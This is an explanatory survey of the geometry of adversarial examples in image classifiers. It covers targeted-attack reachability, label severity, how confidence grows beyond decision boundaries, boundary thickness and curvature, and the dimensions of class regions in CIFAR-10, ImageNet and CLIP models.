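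With the WordNet targets, a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on the network EfficientNetV2-B0 reached the similar class for 30 per cent of pictures and the dissimilar class for 4 per cent. A single-step sign attack reached them for 27 and 2 per cent, and PGD reached both for practically every picture. A strong attack can therefore produce almost any label its user chooses, so one can learn little about the network from how absurd that label is.

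When the weak single-step attack targeted dissimilar classes, it changed the label of 88 per cent of the pictures but produced the target class for only 2 per cent. The label after a weak targeted attack may therefore be neither the class the attacker wanted nor the one whose boundary was closest to the original picture.

Kumano and colleagues studied an attacker who wants a serious error, such as a cat labelled as a speed-limit sign, but has no particular class in mind. Their program ranks the classes outside the correct superclass by their logits on the clean picture, then runs an attack targeting each in turn until one succeeds. On undefended CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, the first targeted attack moved every picture out of its superclass.

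On a robust CIFAR-100 model, targeting only the class with the highest clean logit outside the correct superclass left 28.2 per cent of pictures in the correct superclass. Targeting every outside class lowered this to 25.4 per cent but took 138 minutes instead of one. The clean logits were therefore a good but imperfect guide to which classes the attack could reach. For 2.8 per cent of the pictures, the attack failed with the highest-ranked outside class but succeeded with a lower-ranked one.

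### The argument that a few inputs can reach any class

Theory also gives a reason to expect that every class, however absurd, is within reach. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue that in a network with m classes, changing about m input values should be enough to make the network assign any picture to any class.

1. Take a picture x that the network labels correctly and any picture y from the desired class. The two can be completely different.
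2. Draw a straight line from x to y. As the input moves along it, the network's m output scores trace a path from the scores of x to the scores of y.
3. Return to x, choose m input values that may change, and freeze all the others.
4. Close to x the network is linear, so an m by m matrix describes how the m free inputs affect the m scores. If the matrix has an inverse, one can solve for the input change that moves the scores a little way along the path.
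5. Repeat with a new matrix whenever the network switches to a different linear piece, until the scores equal those of y.

The altered picture then has exactly the same scores as y, and so the same label, but differs from x in only m values. Every step of the procedure changes the same m inputs, so taking more steps doesn't raise the count. In practice the procedure can get stuck where two linear pieces meet, so Shamir and colleagues allow one extra input.

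The method was tested on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with ten classes and 784 input pixels. It found no adversarial examples when it could change ten pixels. With eleven, it made the network classify a picture of a 7 as every other digit, using the same eleven pixels each time. When the target was a 3, the logit for 3 was 18.69 and the next highest was 8.84, which gives 99.99 per cent confidence. Because the method copies all the scores of y, it could also produce a low-confidence error if y's top scores were nearly tied.

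The assumptions are strong. The network must be piecewise linear, as it is when it uses the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The attacker needs full access to the network and unlimited numerical precision. The most important assumption is that the chosen inputs can take any value, while a real pixel has to stay between black and white. The argument limits the number of changed inputs but not the size of the changes, so it doesn't apply to L2 distances. Shamir and colleagues also didn't prove that the procedure always reaches its goal, since it could take ever smaller steps without getting there.

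By this argument, changing about 1,001 of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image, or 0.7 per cent, should be enough to move it into any other class. It is therefore unsurprising that a picture of a dog can be altered so that it is classified as a teapot. But the count is the same for every class, so the argument is no reason to think that teapot is closer to dog than wolf is.

### Checking an implausible label

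Most attack papers report only the fooling rate, the share of pictures whose predicted label changed. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) argues that this rate counts every wrong label equally. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) proposes measuring how far apart the right and wrong labels are in a tree of classes.

*Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) averages path similarity over a network's errors. Path similarity is usually 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of links between the two classes. Wu–Palmer similarity is twice the depth of the classes' closest shared ancestor, divided by the sum of the classes' own depths. For example, a small tree might have "thing" at depth 1, "animal" and "artefact" at depth 2, "canine" and "vessel" at depth 3, and dog, wolf and teapot at depth 4. The closest shared ancestor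 of dog and wolf is "canine", so their Wu–Palmer similarity is 6/8, or 0.75, and their path similarity is 1/3. Dog and teapot share only "thing", so their Wu–Palmer similarity is 2/8, or 0.25, and their path similarity is 1/7.

WordNet gives many distant pairs of classes the same score, so it is a poor way to tell which of two implausible labels is further from the right one. Filus and Cruz-Duarte instead use a language model to turn the class names into vectors and take the cosine between them. They also rank all classes by how closely their weights in the vision network resemble those of the right class. On ImageNet, the rank runs from 0.001 for the most similar class to 1 for the least similar.

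An analyst with an implausible label should first find out whether the attack was targeted. If it was not, three comparisons are worth making.

- Look up the wrong class's rank and probability for the clean picture. If it was already in the top five, the change of label is ordinary, however strange the word sounds.
- Measure its similarity to the right class in WordNet. A class that is remote in the tree but ranked highly on the clean picture suggests a shared background, a second object in the picture or a similar shape. If the class is remote and ranked low, like teapot in the example, estimate the distance to each class from its gap and gradient norm.
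- Run the same attack on a few hundred other pictures and count the labels. If deer keep turning into frogs, the cause probably lies in that pair of classes. If "teapot" turns up for dogs, cars and buildings alike, it lies in how the network treats "teapot". If it turns up once, it is probably peculiar to that photograph.

Repeating the attack on other networks also helps, though adversarial training changes the mix of nearby classes. Schwinn and colleagues show several pictures to which all their models gave the same wrong label under attack. For example, the models labeled a ship in the air as a plane, and a golf cart and an ambulance as trucks, though the dataset labels both vehicles as cars. The dataset's label for such pictures is open to question.

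## Testing how fast confidence rises beyond the boundary

A minimum-distance attack can make a classifier label a picture of a dog "teapot" with 51 per cent confidence. That near-tie shows that the picture has only just entered the teapot region, but not how confidence changes further in. Confidence might reach 99 per cent after a slightly larger change, or it might never get far above one half. Researchers can find out by continuing to change the picture after the label has flipped.

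### Continuing in the same direction

The test needs only the original picture, the altered one and access to the scores.

1. Subtract the original from the altered picture to get the change δ.
2. Add larger and larger multiples of δ to the original, from zero to about three times δ, keeping every pixel value within its valid range.
3. Record the scores of all classes at each step.
4. Plot the confidence in the new class, and its logit gap over the original class, against the size of the change.

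The wrong region is deep in this direction if confidence climbs towards 100 per cent and stays there, and shallow if confidence levels off at a low value or the classifier soon switches to another class.

Suppose that only two classes have any significant probability, that they tie at a distance d0 from the original, and that beyond the tie the wrong class's lead grows by s logits per unit of distance. At distance d the lead is s × (d − d0), so the confidence in the wrong class is

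p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (d − d0)))

Setting p to 0.9 and solving for d gives

d = d0 + ln(9) / s

In the dog and teapot example, the tie was at 1.4 and the gap changed by 5 per unit. Confidence therefore reaches 90 per cent at 1.4 + 2.20/5, or 1.84, a change only 31 per cent larger than the one that produced the tie. The table compares this slope with two gentler ones.

| Slope beyond the tie | Distance at 51% | Distance at 90% | Distance at 99% |
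|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.84 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 3.60 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 5.79 | 10.59 |

An attack that stops just past the boundary would produce about 51 per cent confidence in all three cases, so a high-confidence error may still lie very close to a 51 per cent result.

A third class slows the rise in confidence. Wolf still had 23 per cent when dog and teapot tied. If each of the three logits keeps changing at its current rate, teapot has 82 per cent at a change of 1.84 and reaches 90 per cent at about 1.99, which is 42 per cent larger than the change at the tie.

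If the network is linear along the whole line, the curve can also be predicted from the original picture. The slope s is then the same on both sides of the boundary, so the original gap is s × d0, here 7, where d0 is the distance to the tie. At twice that distance, the wrong class leads by 7. The extra change needed past the boundary to reach 90 per cent confidence in the wrong class, as a fraction of d0, is ln(9) divided by the original gap. Near-linear networks that are very confident about ordinary pictures should therefore be very confident about wrong labels a short way past the boundary.

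A low curve is weaker evidence than a high one because the direction that reaches the boundary fastest may not be the one that raises the wrong class's score fastest beyond it. Before calling a region shallow, an analyst should also run a targeted attack on the new class with a budget of perhaps 1.5 or 2 times the distance to the boundary. Some attacks can't continue in the same direction. For example, a one-pixel attack that has already turned its pixel from black to white can't make it any brighter.

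### The panda and other early measurements

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* contains the best-known confident error. GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. The fast gradient sign method then changed every pixel value by 0.007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. GoogLeNet labelled the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

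The method does not check where the boundary is. A score of 99.3 per cent requires a lead of at least 4.95 logits, so the picture's scores ended well past a tie, although each pixel value changed by only about one grey level. A minimum-distance attack on the same photograph, using unrounded pixel values, could have stopped at 51 per cent.

The same paper reports several networks' error rates under this attack and their confidence in those errors. The maxout networks use units that return the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network scores a class by how close the input is to a stored centre.

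| Network | Data | Change per value | Error rate | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout, adversarially trained | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The MNIST changes are large, a quarter of the range from black to white, though people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 change is measured on rescaled pixel values. Adversarial training removed most of the errors but left the network fairly confident in the errors that remained.

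Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also tested how confidence varies with distance, using one picture of a 4. They varied the size of the change to the picture and plotted all ten logits of an ordinary maxout network. The logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. The wrong labels held over a wide range of sizes, and the scores became more extreme as the change grew. This matches the deep region of misclassification that the linear calculation predicts, though one digit is a small sample.

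### Why the RBF network had low confidence when fooled

The RBF network is the exception in the table. Its mean confidence was 60.6 per cent on clean digits and only 1.2 per cent on its mistakes under attack. The paper doesn't give the network's accuracy on clean digits, so it is unclear how much of the 55.4 per cent error rate the attack caused. The paper also notes that RBF units generalise poorly, and the deeper RBF networks that resisted attacks all had high error even on their training pictures.

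A softmax classifier with ten classes can't produce a winning score of 1.2 per cent, because its highest score must be at least 10 per cent. The RBF network scores each class separately, and these scores needn't sum to 1. They can all be close to zero when the input is far from every centre.

A one-dimensional example shows how much normalisation can change confidence. Two classes have centres at 0 and 4, and each score is exp(−d²/4), where d is the distance to the class's centre. An input at 8 scores 0.0000001 for the first class and 0.018, or 1.8 per cent, for the second. Dividing both scores by their sum, as softmax would, raises the second to more than 99.99 per cent. The logarithm of the ratio between the scores is linear in the input because the squared terms cancel, so the normalised RBF classifier is as confident far from the data as an ordinary linear one.

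Li, Fan and colleagues, in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tested the effect of this constraint directly. They trained one network with softmax and another with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, then plotted accuracy and confidence against the strength of the attack. The network without the constraint was less confident under attack but not more robust. Its accuracy fell less under weak attacks but more under strong ones.

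Li and colleagues describe two phases in these curves. First the correct class loses probability until the label changes, then the wrong class gains probability. Different pictures reach the second phase at different strengths, so a curve averaged over a whole test set doesn't show how confidence changes for a single picture.

### Boundary thickness

In *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) measure how steeply the scores change. They draw a line from a picture to an adversarial version of it and calculate, at each point, the original class's probability minus the target class's. Boundary thickness is the length of the part of the line where this difference lies between two chosen values, α and β, averaged over many pictures. With α = −0.75 and β = 0.75, thickness is the distance from a 0.75 lead in probability for one class to an equal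 lead for the other.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the thickness is

( ln((1 + β)/(1 − β)) − ln((1 + α)/(1 − α)) ) / s

where s is again the slope of the logit gap. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues set α to 0 and β to 0.75, which gives ln(7)/s, or 0.39 for a slope of 5. These settings cover only the original class's side of the boundary. In a linear classifier the other side is the same, but in a deep network it may not be, so someone who wants to know how fast the wrong class's confidence rises should measure from −0.75 to 0.

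The team measured boundary thickness on CIFAR-10 with 320 pictures at a time and 128 points on each line. Boundaries were thinnest in networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They were thicker with the usual penalty and thickest with mixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures and their labels. Accuracy on pictures with noise, blur and other damage rose in the same order. Among adversarially trained networks, those with thicker boundaries resisted attacks better, and their resistance fell less from training pictures to test pictures. The average distance to the boundary, which the team could only estimate, did not distinguish the more robust of these networks from the less robust.

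A thicker boundary was still a poor defence by itself. The mixup network kept only 2.0 per cent accuracy against PGD with a budget of 8/255. Yang and colleagues found that also training on images blended with pure noise thickened the boundary further and raised this accuracy to 11.7 per cent.

Thickness is also hard to interpret as geometry because it depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling the temperature halves s and doubles the thickness without moving any boundary. Weight decay can likewise thicken a boundary just by keeping the weights small, which shrinks the logits. The experiments show that thickness and robustness often rise together, but not that a gentler slope causes the robustness.

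### The neighbourhoods of adversarial examples

Scores along a single line describe only one direction from an input. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) examined many. For each CIFAR-10 picture, the researchers chose 1,000 random directions at right angles to one another. They moved along each in steps of 2 grey levels, measured as the root mean square (RMS) change per pixel value, until the label changed, then recorded the distance and the new class. For MNIST, they used 784 directions, both forwards and backwards.

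They did this for clean pictures and for three kinds of adversarial example. The first came from Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 0, which stops when the top two classes' scores tie. The second came from OptMargin, their own version of that attack, which looks for a small change that fools the network on the picture and on 19 slightly shifted copies. The third came from the fast gradient sign method.

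A short step in most directions from the κ = 0 examples led back to the original class. Clean pictures were farther from a boundary and usually had a greater mix of classes around them, although the difference in mix was smaller on CIFAR-10. The OptMargin and sign-method examples survived more random noise than the κ = 0 examples but less than clean pictures.

Moving from a fragile example to a sturdier one required only a slightly larger change. The table gives the average size of the successful changes on CIFAR-10, in RMS grey levels out of 255, with the success rate in brackets. The last row comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack with a required lead of 40 logits.

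| Attack | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | 0.82 (100%) | 3.83 (100%) |
| OptMargin | 1.13 (100%) | 4.08 (100%) |
| κ = 40 | 2.86 (100%) | 37.4 (73%) |

He and colleagues tested these examples on a defence that labels 100 random points around a picture and takes the majority vote. On the standard network, the vote recovered the right label for 71 per cent of the κ = 0 examples but only 5 per cent of the OptMargin examples. The OptMargin changes were about 37 per cent larger, which moved the pictures far enough into the wrong region for most nearby points to share the wrong label.

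They also trained a small network to tell clean pictures from attacked ones by their boundary distances and neighbouring classes. On 100 ImageNet test pictures, it missed none of the κ = 0 examples and 3 per cent of the OptMargin examples, with false alarms on 1 and 4 per cent of clean pictures respectively. On the sign-method examples, it missed 41 per cent and raised false alarms on 39 per cent of clean pictures, not much better than guessing. The sign method had moved pictures about 59 times as far as the κ = 0 attack. A picture deep inside a wrong region can therefore have surroundings much like those of a correctly labelled picture. The samples were small, and distances measured in random directions are a poor guide to the distance to the nearest boundary.

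*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes a related "false stability" in images altered to fool the image-text model CLIP. The paper's defence uses CLIP's own image encoder to push such an image away from the position the attack gave it.

### Confidence of standard and robust models

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) made the widest comparison of standard and robust models in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. They collected 71 robust models from RobustBench and trained a standard counterpart for each architecture. They compared the models' mean confidence on right and wrong answers for clean images and images attacked in two ways.

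On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard models were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Under PGD attacks, they were even more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Robust models were less confident overall, and their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. The few ImageNet models showed the same tendency, but Grabinski and colleagues caution against generalising from them.

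They report a mean calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for standard models and 0.19 for robust ones. The first figure can't be the usual weighted average of the gap between confidence and accuracy, because a network that is right 94 per cent of the time, as standard CIFAR-10 networks often are, can be overconfident by at most 6 percentage points on average. The paper's formula has an adjustable exponent, and a high exponent gives more weight to the bins with the largest gaps, which may explain why the figures are so large.

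On examples from the second attack, Squares, the confidence of standard models separated right from wrong answers almost as well as that of robust models. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust models have overfitted to attacks like those in their training. The stopping rule could also explain much of this result, because Squares stops when the label changes, while PGD keeps raising the error within its budget.

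Robust models can also be very confident outside the range of changes they saw in training. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) found that ordinary adversarial training gives high-confidence predictions even on unreasonable inputs, and suggested that this happens because the model is trained to be highly confident throughout that range. Its alternative trains the network to become less confident as an attacked picture moves away from the original, and the low confidence carries over to larger changes. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) started from random noise and altered it over 100 steps to raise the score of one class. Two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models assigned 100 per cent confidence to the resulting images for each of the ten classes, though most of the images didn't look like anything recognisable.

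### Results since 2025

Most of the recent evidence is about CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog". The logit for each class is the cosine similarity between the picture and that class's text, divided by a temperature τ learned in training.

In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP by changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, or one grey level. On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, CLIP was often less uncertain about the attacked pictures than about the clean ones. So a newer kind of model, trained on image-text pairs instead of a fixed list of labels, can still be confidently wrong about pictures within one grey level of a photograph.

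Such scores depend heavily on τ. With two classes and τ = 0.01, a difference of 0.022 between the cosine similarities gives 90 per cent confidence. With τ = 0.07, the value Lu and colleagues use in their method, the same difference gives 58 per cent. Rescaling alone does not correct wrong labels, so their method also retrains the image encoder on attacked images. They report better-calibrated uncertainty with competitive robustness.

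Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, note that the same model keeps high confidence on some pictures under large changes but changes its label for others after minor noise. An attack can also lower confidence without reaching a boundary. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) shows one adversarial picture that a network still labels correctly with only 2.3 per cent confidence, and another that it mislabels with 76 per cent confidence.

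Hekler and colleagues found that two vision transformers, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident. But they measured this on unattacked images, so the finding is at most suggestive about how steeply confidence rises once an attack has crossed a boundary.

### Better geometry or smaller logits

A robust model's lower confidence on errors could mean that its regions have a different shape, or only that its logits are smaller. We can roughly separate the two using measurements by He and colleagues. On the standard network, a lead of 40 logits required an extra 2.04 grey levels beyond the tie, or about 20 logits per grey level. On the adversarially trained network, the same lead required an extra 33.6 grey levels, or 1.2 logits per grey level, a slope about 16 times gentler.

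Part of that difference is geometric, because the tie was 4.6 times farther away in the adversarially trained network, and changing the temperature cannot move a tie. Dividing the standard network's logits by 3.5 could reproduce the remaining factor of about 3.5. This estimate assumes that the gap grows evenly, which is doubtful over 37 grey levels, and it excludes the 27 per cent of pictures on which the κ = 40 attack failed.

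Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, found both kinds of change in networks for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered the largest logits and the logit gaps, with many gaps near zero and few above 5. It also changed which pictures a network was confident about. When the pictures in each class were ranked by confidence, 11.8 per cent had very different ranks in standard and adversarially trained networks, compared with 1.1 per cent between two adversarially trained ones. The order of the likely wrong classes changed too, which rescaling the logits by a single temperature cannot do.

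Shrinking the logits alone has a poor record as a defence. Seguin and colleagues cite several studies in which penalties on large logits gave little real robustness unless the training images were also perturbed. In Li and colleagues' experiments, stronger weight decay was clearly associated with lower confidence under attack but had no conclusive effect on accuracy. Grabinski and colleagues found two architectures with unusually low confidence, both with and without adversarial training, that were not necessarily better calibrated. The most extreme case is Jin and Rinard's underconfident model, which fell to about 1 per cent accuracy under a strong attack.

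Lower confidence on errors does not by itself show better geometry, although adversarial training usually produces both. To compare two networks fairly, an analyst can rescale one network's logits until both have the same average logit gap on clean pictures, then plot the confidence curves again. If the curves now match, the original difference came only from scale. If one network's boundaries are still farther from the clean pictures, or its confidence still rises more slowly beyond them, the difference comes from how its logits change across the space of pictures.

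## Mapping the regions around an image

An adversarial example is a single point just past a decision boundary, so it does not show whether boundaries lie equally close in very many other directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 independent directions to check. Researchers have searched for nearby boundaries one direction at a time, taken random slices through the space of images, connected images by paths, and estimated the total area of the boundaries. Their results can seem contradictory because almost every image is close to a boundary, yet adding random noise rarely moves an image across one.

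### Why random noise misses a close boundary

Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance r from a picture. Only the part of a change that points straight at the boundary brings the picture closer to it, and a random change has very little of that part. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, cite a theorem that random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost certainly close to right angles with one another. In D dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√D. A picture that moves in a random direction must therefore travel about √D times as far:

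distance in a random direction ≈ r × √D

The factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never meet it.

If r is 0.2 on CIFAR-10, a random change with an L2 norm of 2, ten times r, crosses the boundary about once in 66 million tries. At twenty times r it crosses about once in 360 tries, and at 55 times r about once in six. A change of 55 times r has an L2 norm of 11, or about 51 grey levels per pixel value, which is very visible, while the attack needs less than one grey level per value.

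An attacker who can search only a random slice of the space does much better than one who tries a single random direction. If a flat boundary lies at distance r from the image in a space of D dimensions, the best direction in a random slice of d dimensions meets it at a distance of about r × √(D/d).

| Directions available | Distance, CIFAR-10 | Distance, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One random direction | 55 r | 388 r |
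| Random slice of 10 dimensions | 18 r | 123 r |
| Random slice of 50 dimensions | 7.8 r | 55 r |
| Random slice of 500 dimensions | 2.5 r | 17 r |
| All dimensions | r | r |

Real boundaries are not perfectly flat, and a picture has several of them around it, so the exact factors will differ.

### Searching for one close direction after another

The most detailed survey of the directions around a picture is *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, by Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues. Their method works as follows:

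1. Find the smallest change that alters the label, keeping every pixel value valid.
2. Find the smallest such change at right angles to the first.
3. Repeat, with each new change at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are 50.
4. Draw 100 random directions that mix the changes found so far, and locate the boundary along each by repeated halving.

In steps 1 to 3, the program minimises

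1/L + κ × (length of δ)

subject to the label being wrong. Here L is the cross-entropy loss for the right class, and κ is a weight that the program tunes as it runs (it has nothing to do with Carlini and Wagner's required lead).

The search found 50 directions for every CIFAR-10 picture, so the boundaries must bend around the pictures. If a classifier had two classes and a flat boundary, the first direction would point straight at the boundary, and every direction at right angles to that one would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine independent directions in which any logit gap changes, so, pixel limits aside, the search would stop after at most nine.

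Paiton and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks labelled correctly. They tested a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They report the networks' accuracy after changes of various L2 lengths along the first ten directions. Dividing this by the accuracy on clean images gives the share of the 100 images that change label.

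| L2 length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Robust, 1st direction | Robust, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

In the standard network, a change of 0.25 is almost as likely to alter the label in the tenth direction as in the first. The distance needed to alter the label grows mostly over the first few directions, and continues to grow slowly after the tenth.

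Step 4 tests whether a boundary that is close along each of the 50 directions could still be far away between them. The distance usually changed smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary only occasionally extended much farther out between them. Distances varied less in the adversarially trained network. One hundred samples seem to be enough, since ten repeats for one picture gave mean distances that differed by less than 1 per cent.

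These averages leave out some directions because Paiton and colleagues counted a distance only if the boundary point was a valid image. That kept at least 40 per cent of the sampled directions for the standard network and at least 60 per cent for the robust one. The excluded directions probably include many of the longest distances, so the boundary may be less uniformly close than the averages suggest.

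The changes become visible at about the twentieth direction for the robust network and only after the fiftieth for the standard one. But the length of a change doesn't reliably indicate how visible it is. One ship altered by a change of length 1.12 has parts that look like wheels and could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse altered by one of length 1.2 is still obviously a horse.

Fifty directions are only 1.6 per cent of the 3,072, and the team stopped there because of the computation required. The pictures are tiny, the team tested only four CIFAR-10 networks, and each distance is only an upper bound. The search is greedy, meaning it fixes each direction before looking for the next, so another set of 50 might lie closer overall. On handwritten digits, it found fewer than 30 directions for over 95 per cent of the pictures. Most pixels in those pictures are already black or white,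 so their values can change only one way.

Pixel limits also affect an earlier kind of map by He and colleagues, which measured distances along random directions at right angles to one another. Paiton and colleagues point out that cutting the altered pixels back to their valid range changes these directions. When they checked 100 handwritten digits, no pair of directions was still at right angles, so they covered the space less evenly than intended.

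### How the boundaries bend

A boundary that curves around an image can be close to it in many directions at once. Suppose the nearest boundary point is 0.2 away and, in some two-dimensional cross-section, the boundary is part of a circle around the image. If the circle has a radius of 1, the boundary is 0.6 away at right angles to the direction of the nearest point. If the radius is 10, that distance is 2.0, and if the boundary is flat, a line in that direction never reaches it.

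Curvature is 1 divided by this radius, so a flat boundary has a curvature of zero. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, calculate it at a boundary point as

curvature along v = (v · Hv) / (L2 norm of the gradient of F)

where F is the logit of the original class minus the logit of its rival, H is the table of second derivatives of F, and v is a direction of length 1 along the boundary. For a sphere of radius R around the picture, the formula gives −1/R. Like distance, and unlike boundary thickness, curvature does not depend on the scale of the logits.

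Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in two small networks, LeNet and NiN. The curvature was close to zero in most of the thousands of possible directions. In the rest it was sometimes positive but tended to be negative, so the boundary tended to curve around the picture. A boundary this flat can still be close to the picture in dozens of directions.

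Different pictures shared some of the curved directions. The team collected the most curved ones from 100 training pictures, kept the 200 most widely shared, and found that the boundaries near new pictures also curved along them. Noise confined to these 200 directions changed LeNet's labels far more easily than noise confined to the others. A random change has about 25 per cent of its length within the 200 directions, as expected from √(200/3,072), while adversarial changes had 64 per cent of their length there on LeNet and 60 per cent on NiN. The difference between two ordinary photographs had only about 10 per cent, so blending one photograph into another mostly avoids the directions the network is most sensitive to.

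Paiton and colleagues later measured curvature on 50 pictures, using the first ten directions for each. They derived a formula that they argue corrects inaccuracies in earlier ones, and checked it on simple shapes of known curvature. They trained their networks with a smooth function instead of ReLU because the boundaries of a ReLU network have flat faces and sharp creases, and the formula's second derivatives miss the creases.

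In standard networks, the average curvature near the pictures was again mostly negative. Boundaries were more curved next to the pictures than halfway between two of them, and more curved along the directions found by the attack than along random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundaries in both places, but more near the pictures. The check on the larger network used only ten pictures and eight directions, but its results were similar.

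### Which classes surround a picture

Each of the 50 directions also ends in a wrong class. Paiton and colleagues counted these classes across the ten pictures of each original class and calculated the entropy of their distribution. With nine possible wrong classes, the entropy ranges from zero, if every direction leads to the same class, to ln(9), or 2.20, if all nine are equally common (assuming natural logarithms).

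| Original class | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust | WideResNet, standard | WideResNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
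| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight classes. For cats it rose from 1.56 to 1.97, equivalent to going from about five equally common neighbours to seven, and for deer from 1.41 to 1.98. It fell for birds and ships, from 1.74 to 1.39 in the case of ships. In the WideResNet, it rose for only six classes and fell for cats. The average over all ten classes rose from 1.52 to 1.70 in the first network and from 1.59 to 1.66 in the second. With ten pictures per class and one training run per network, the figures for single classes could easily be due to chance, so I trust the small average rise more.

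The paper concludes that adversarial training makes the classes near a picture less related to it in meaning. Entropy alone can't establish that, because it measures how evenly the nearby classes are mixed and ignores which classes they are. A cat picture surrounded equally by the dog, deer, horse and frog classes has a higher entropy than one surrounded mostly by the truck class, even though its neighbors are closer to it in meaning.

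The result and the finding by Schwinn and colleagues that attacks on robust models turn 60 per cent of misclassified cars into trucks can both hold. Those attacks produced one final label per picture, whereas the entropy covers 50 directions. A robust model can have trucks in the direction that an attack usually takes and many other classes slightly farther away. An analyst who sees an unexpected label should therefore check which direction the attack took before treating that class as the picture's main neighbour.

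### Random slices and the size of a region

Searching outwards from a picture reveals the nearest boundaries but gives little idea of how large the regions behind them are. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, estimated this with random slices:

1. Choose a class, such as "cat", and a training picture of some other class.
2. Choose d random directions at right angles to one another. Together with the picture, they define a slice of d dimensions.
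3. Starting from the picture, search within the slice for the input with the highest confidence in "cat".
4. Repeat ten times with new pictures and directions, then change d.
5. Fit a curve to the results and find the d at which the confidence reaches 50 per cent. Subtract this from 3,072 to get the region's effective dimension.

The subtraction comes from geometry. In a three-dimensional room, an endless line and an endless flat sheet placed at random will meet, but two random lines will almost always miss. Flat objects generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. So if random lines keep hitting an unseen flat object, it must have at least two dimensions. Likewise, if random 50-dimensional slices keep hitting the "cat" region, its effective dimension is about 3,022.

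The regions of a network aren't flat and endless, so Fort and colleagues need a theorem that covers other shapes. It uses the region's Gaussian width, w, which measures how widely the region spreads when seen from the starting picture. To calculate it, one projects the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around that picture and averages its extent over random directions. Gordon's theorem then says that

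chance that a slice misses ≥ 1 − 3.5 × exp(−(√(D − d) − w)² / 18)

whenever w is smaller than √(D − d). A region with a small w is therefore very hard to hit with a small slice. Fort and colleagues take w² as the effective dimension, which puts the changeover from misses to hits at the point where w² + d = D, just as for flat objects.

For a ResNet with over 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to find an input that the network assigned to the chosen class with 50 per cent confidence, so all ten classes had effective dimensions above 3,000. By comparison, about 98 dimensions account for 90 per cent of the variation among the real photographs in one class. The region that the network classifies as "cat" therefore includes many inputs that look nothing like a cat.

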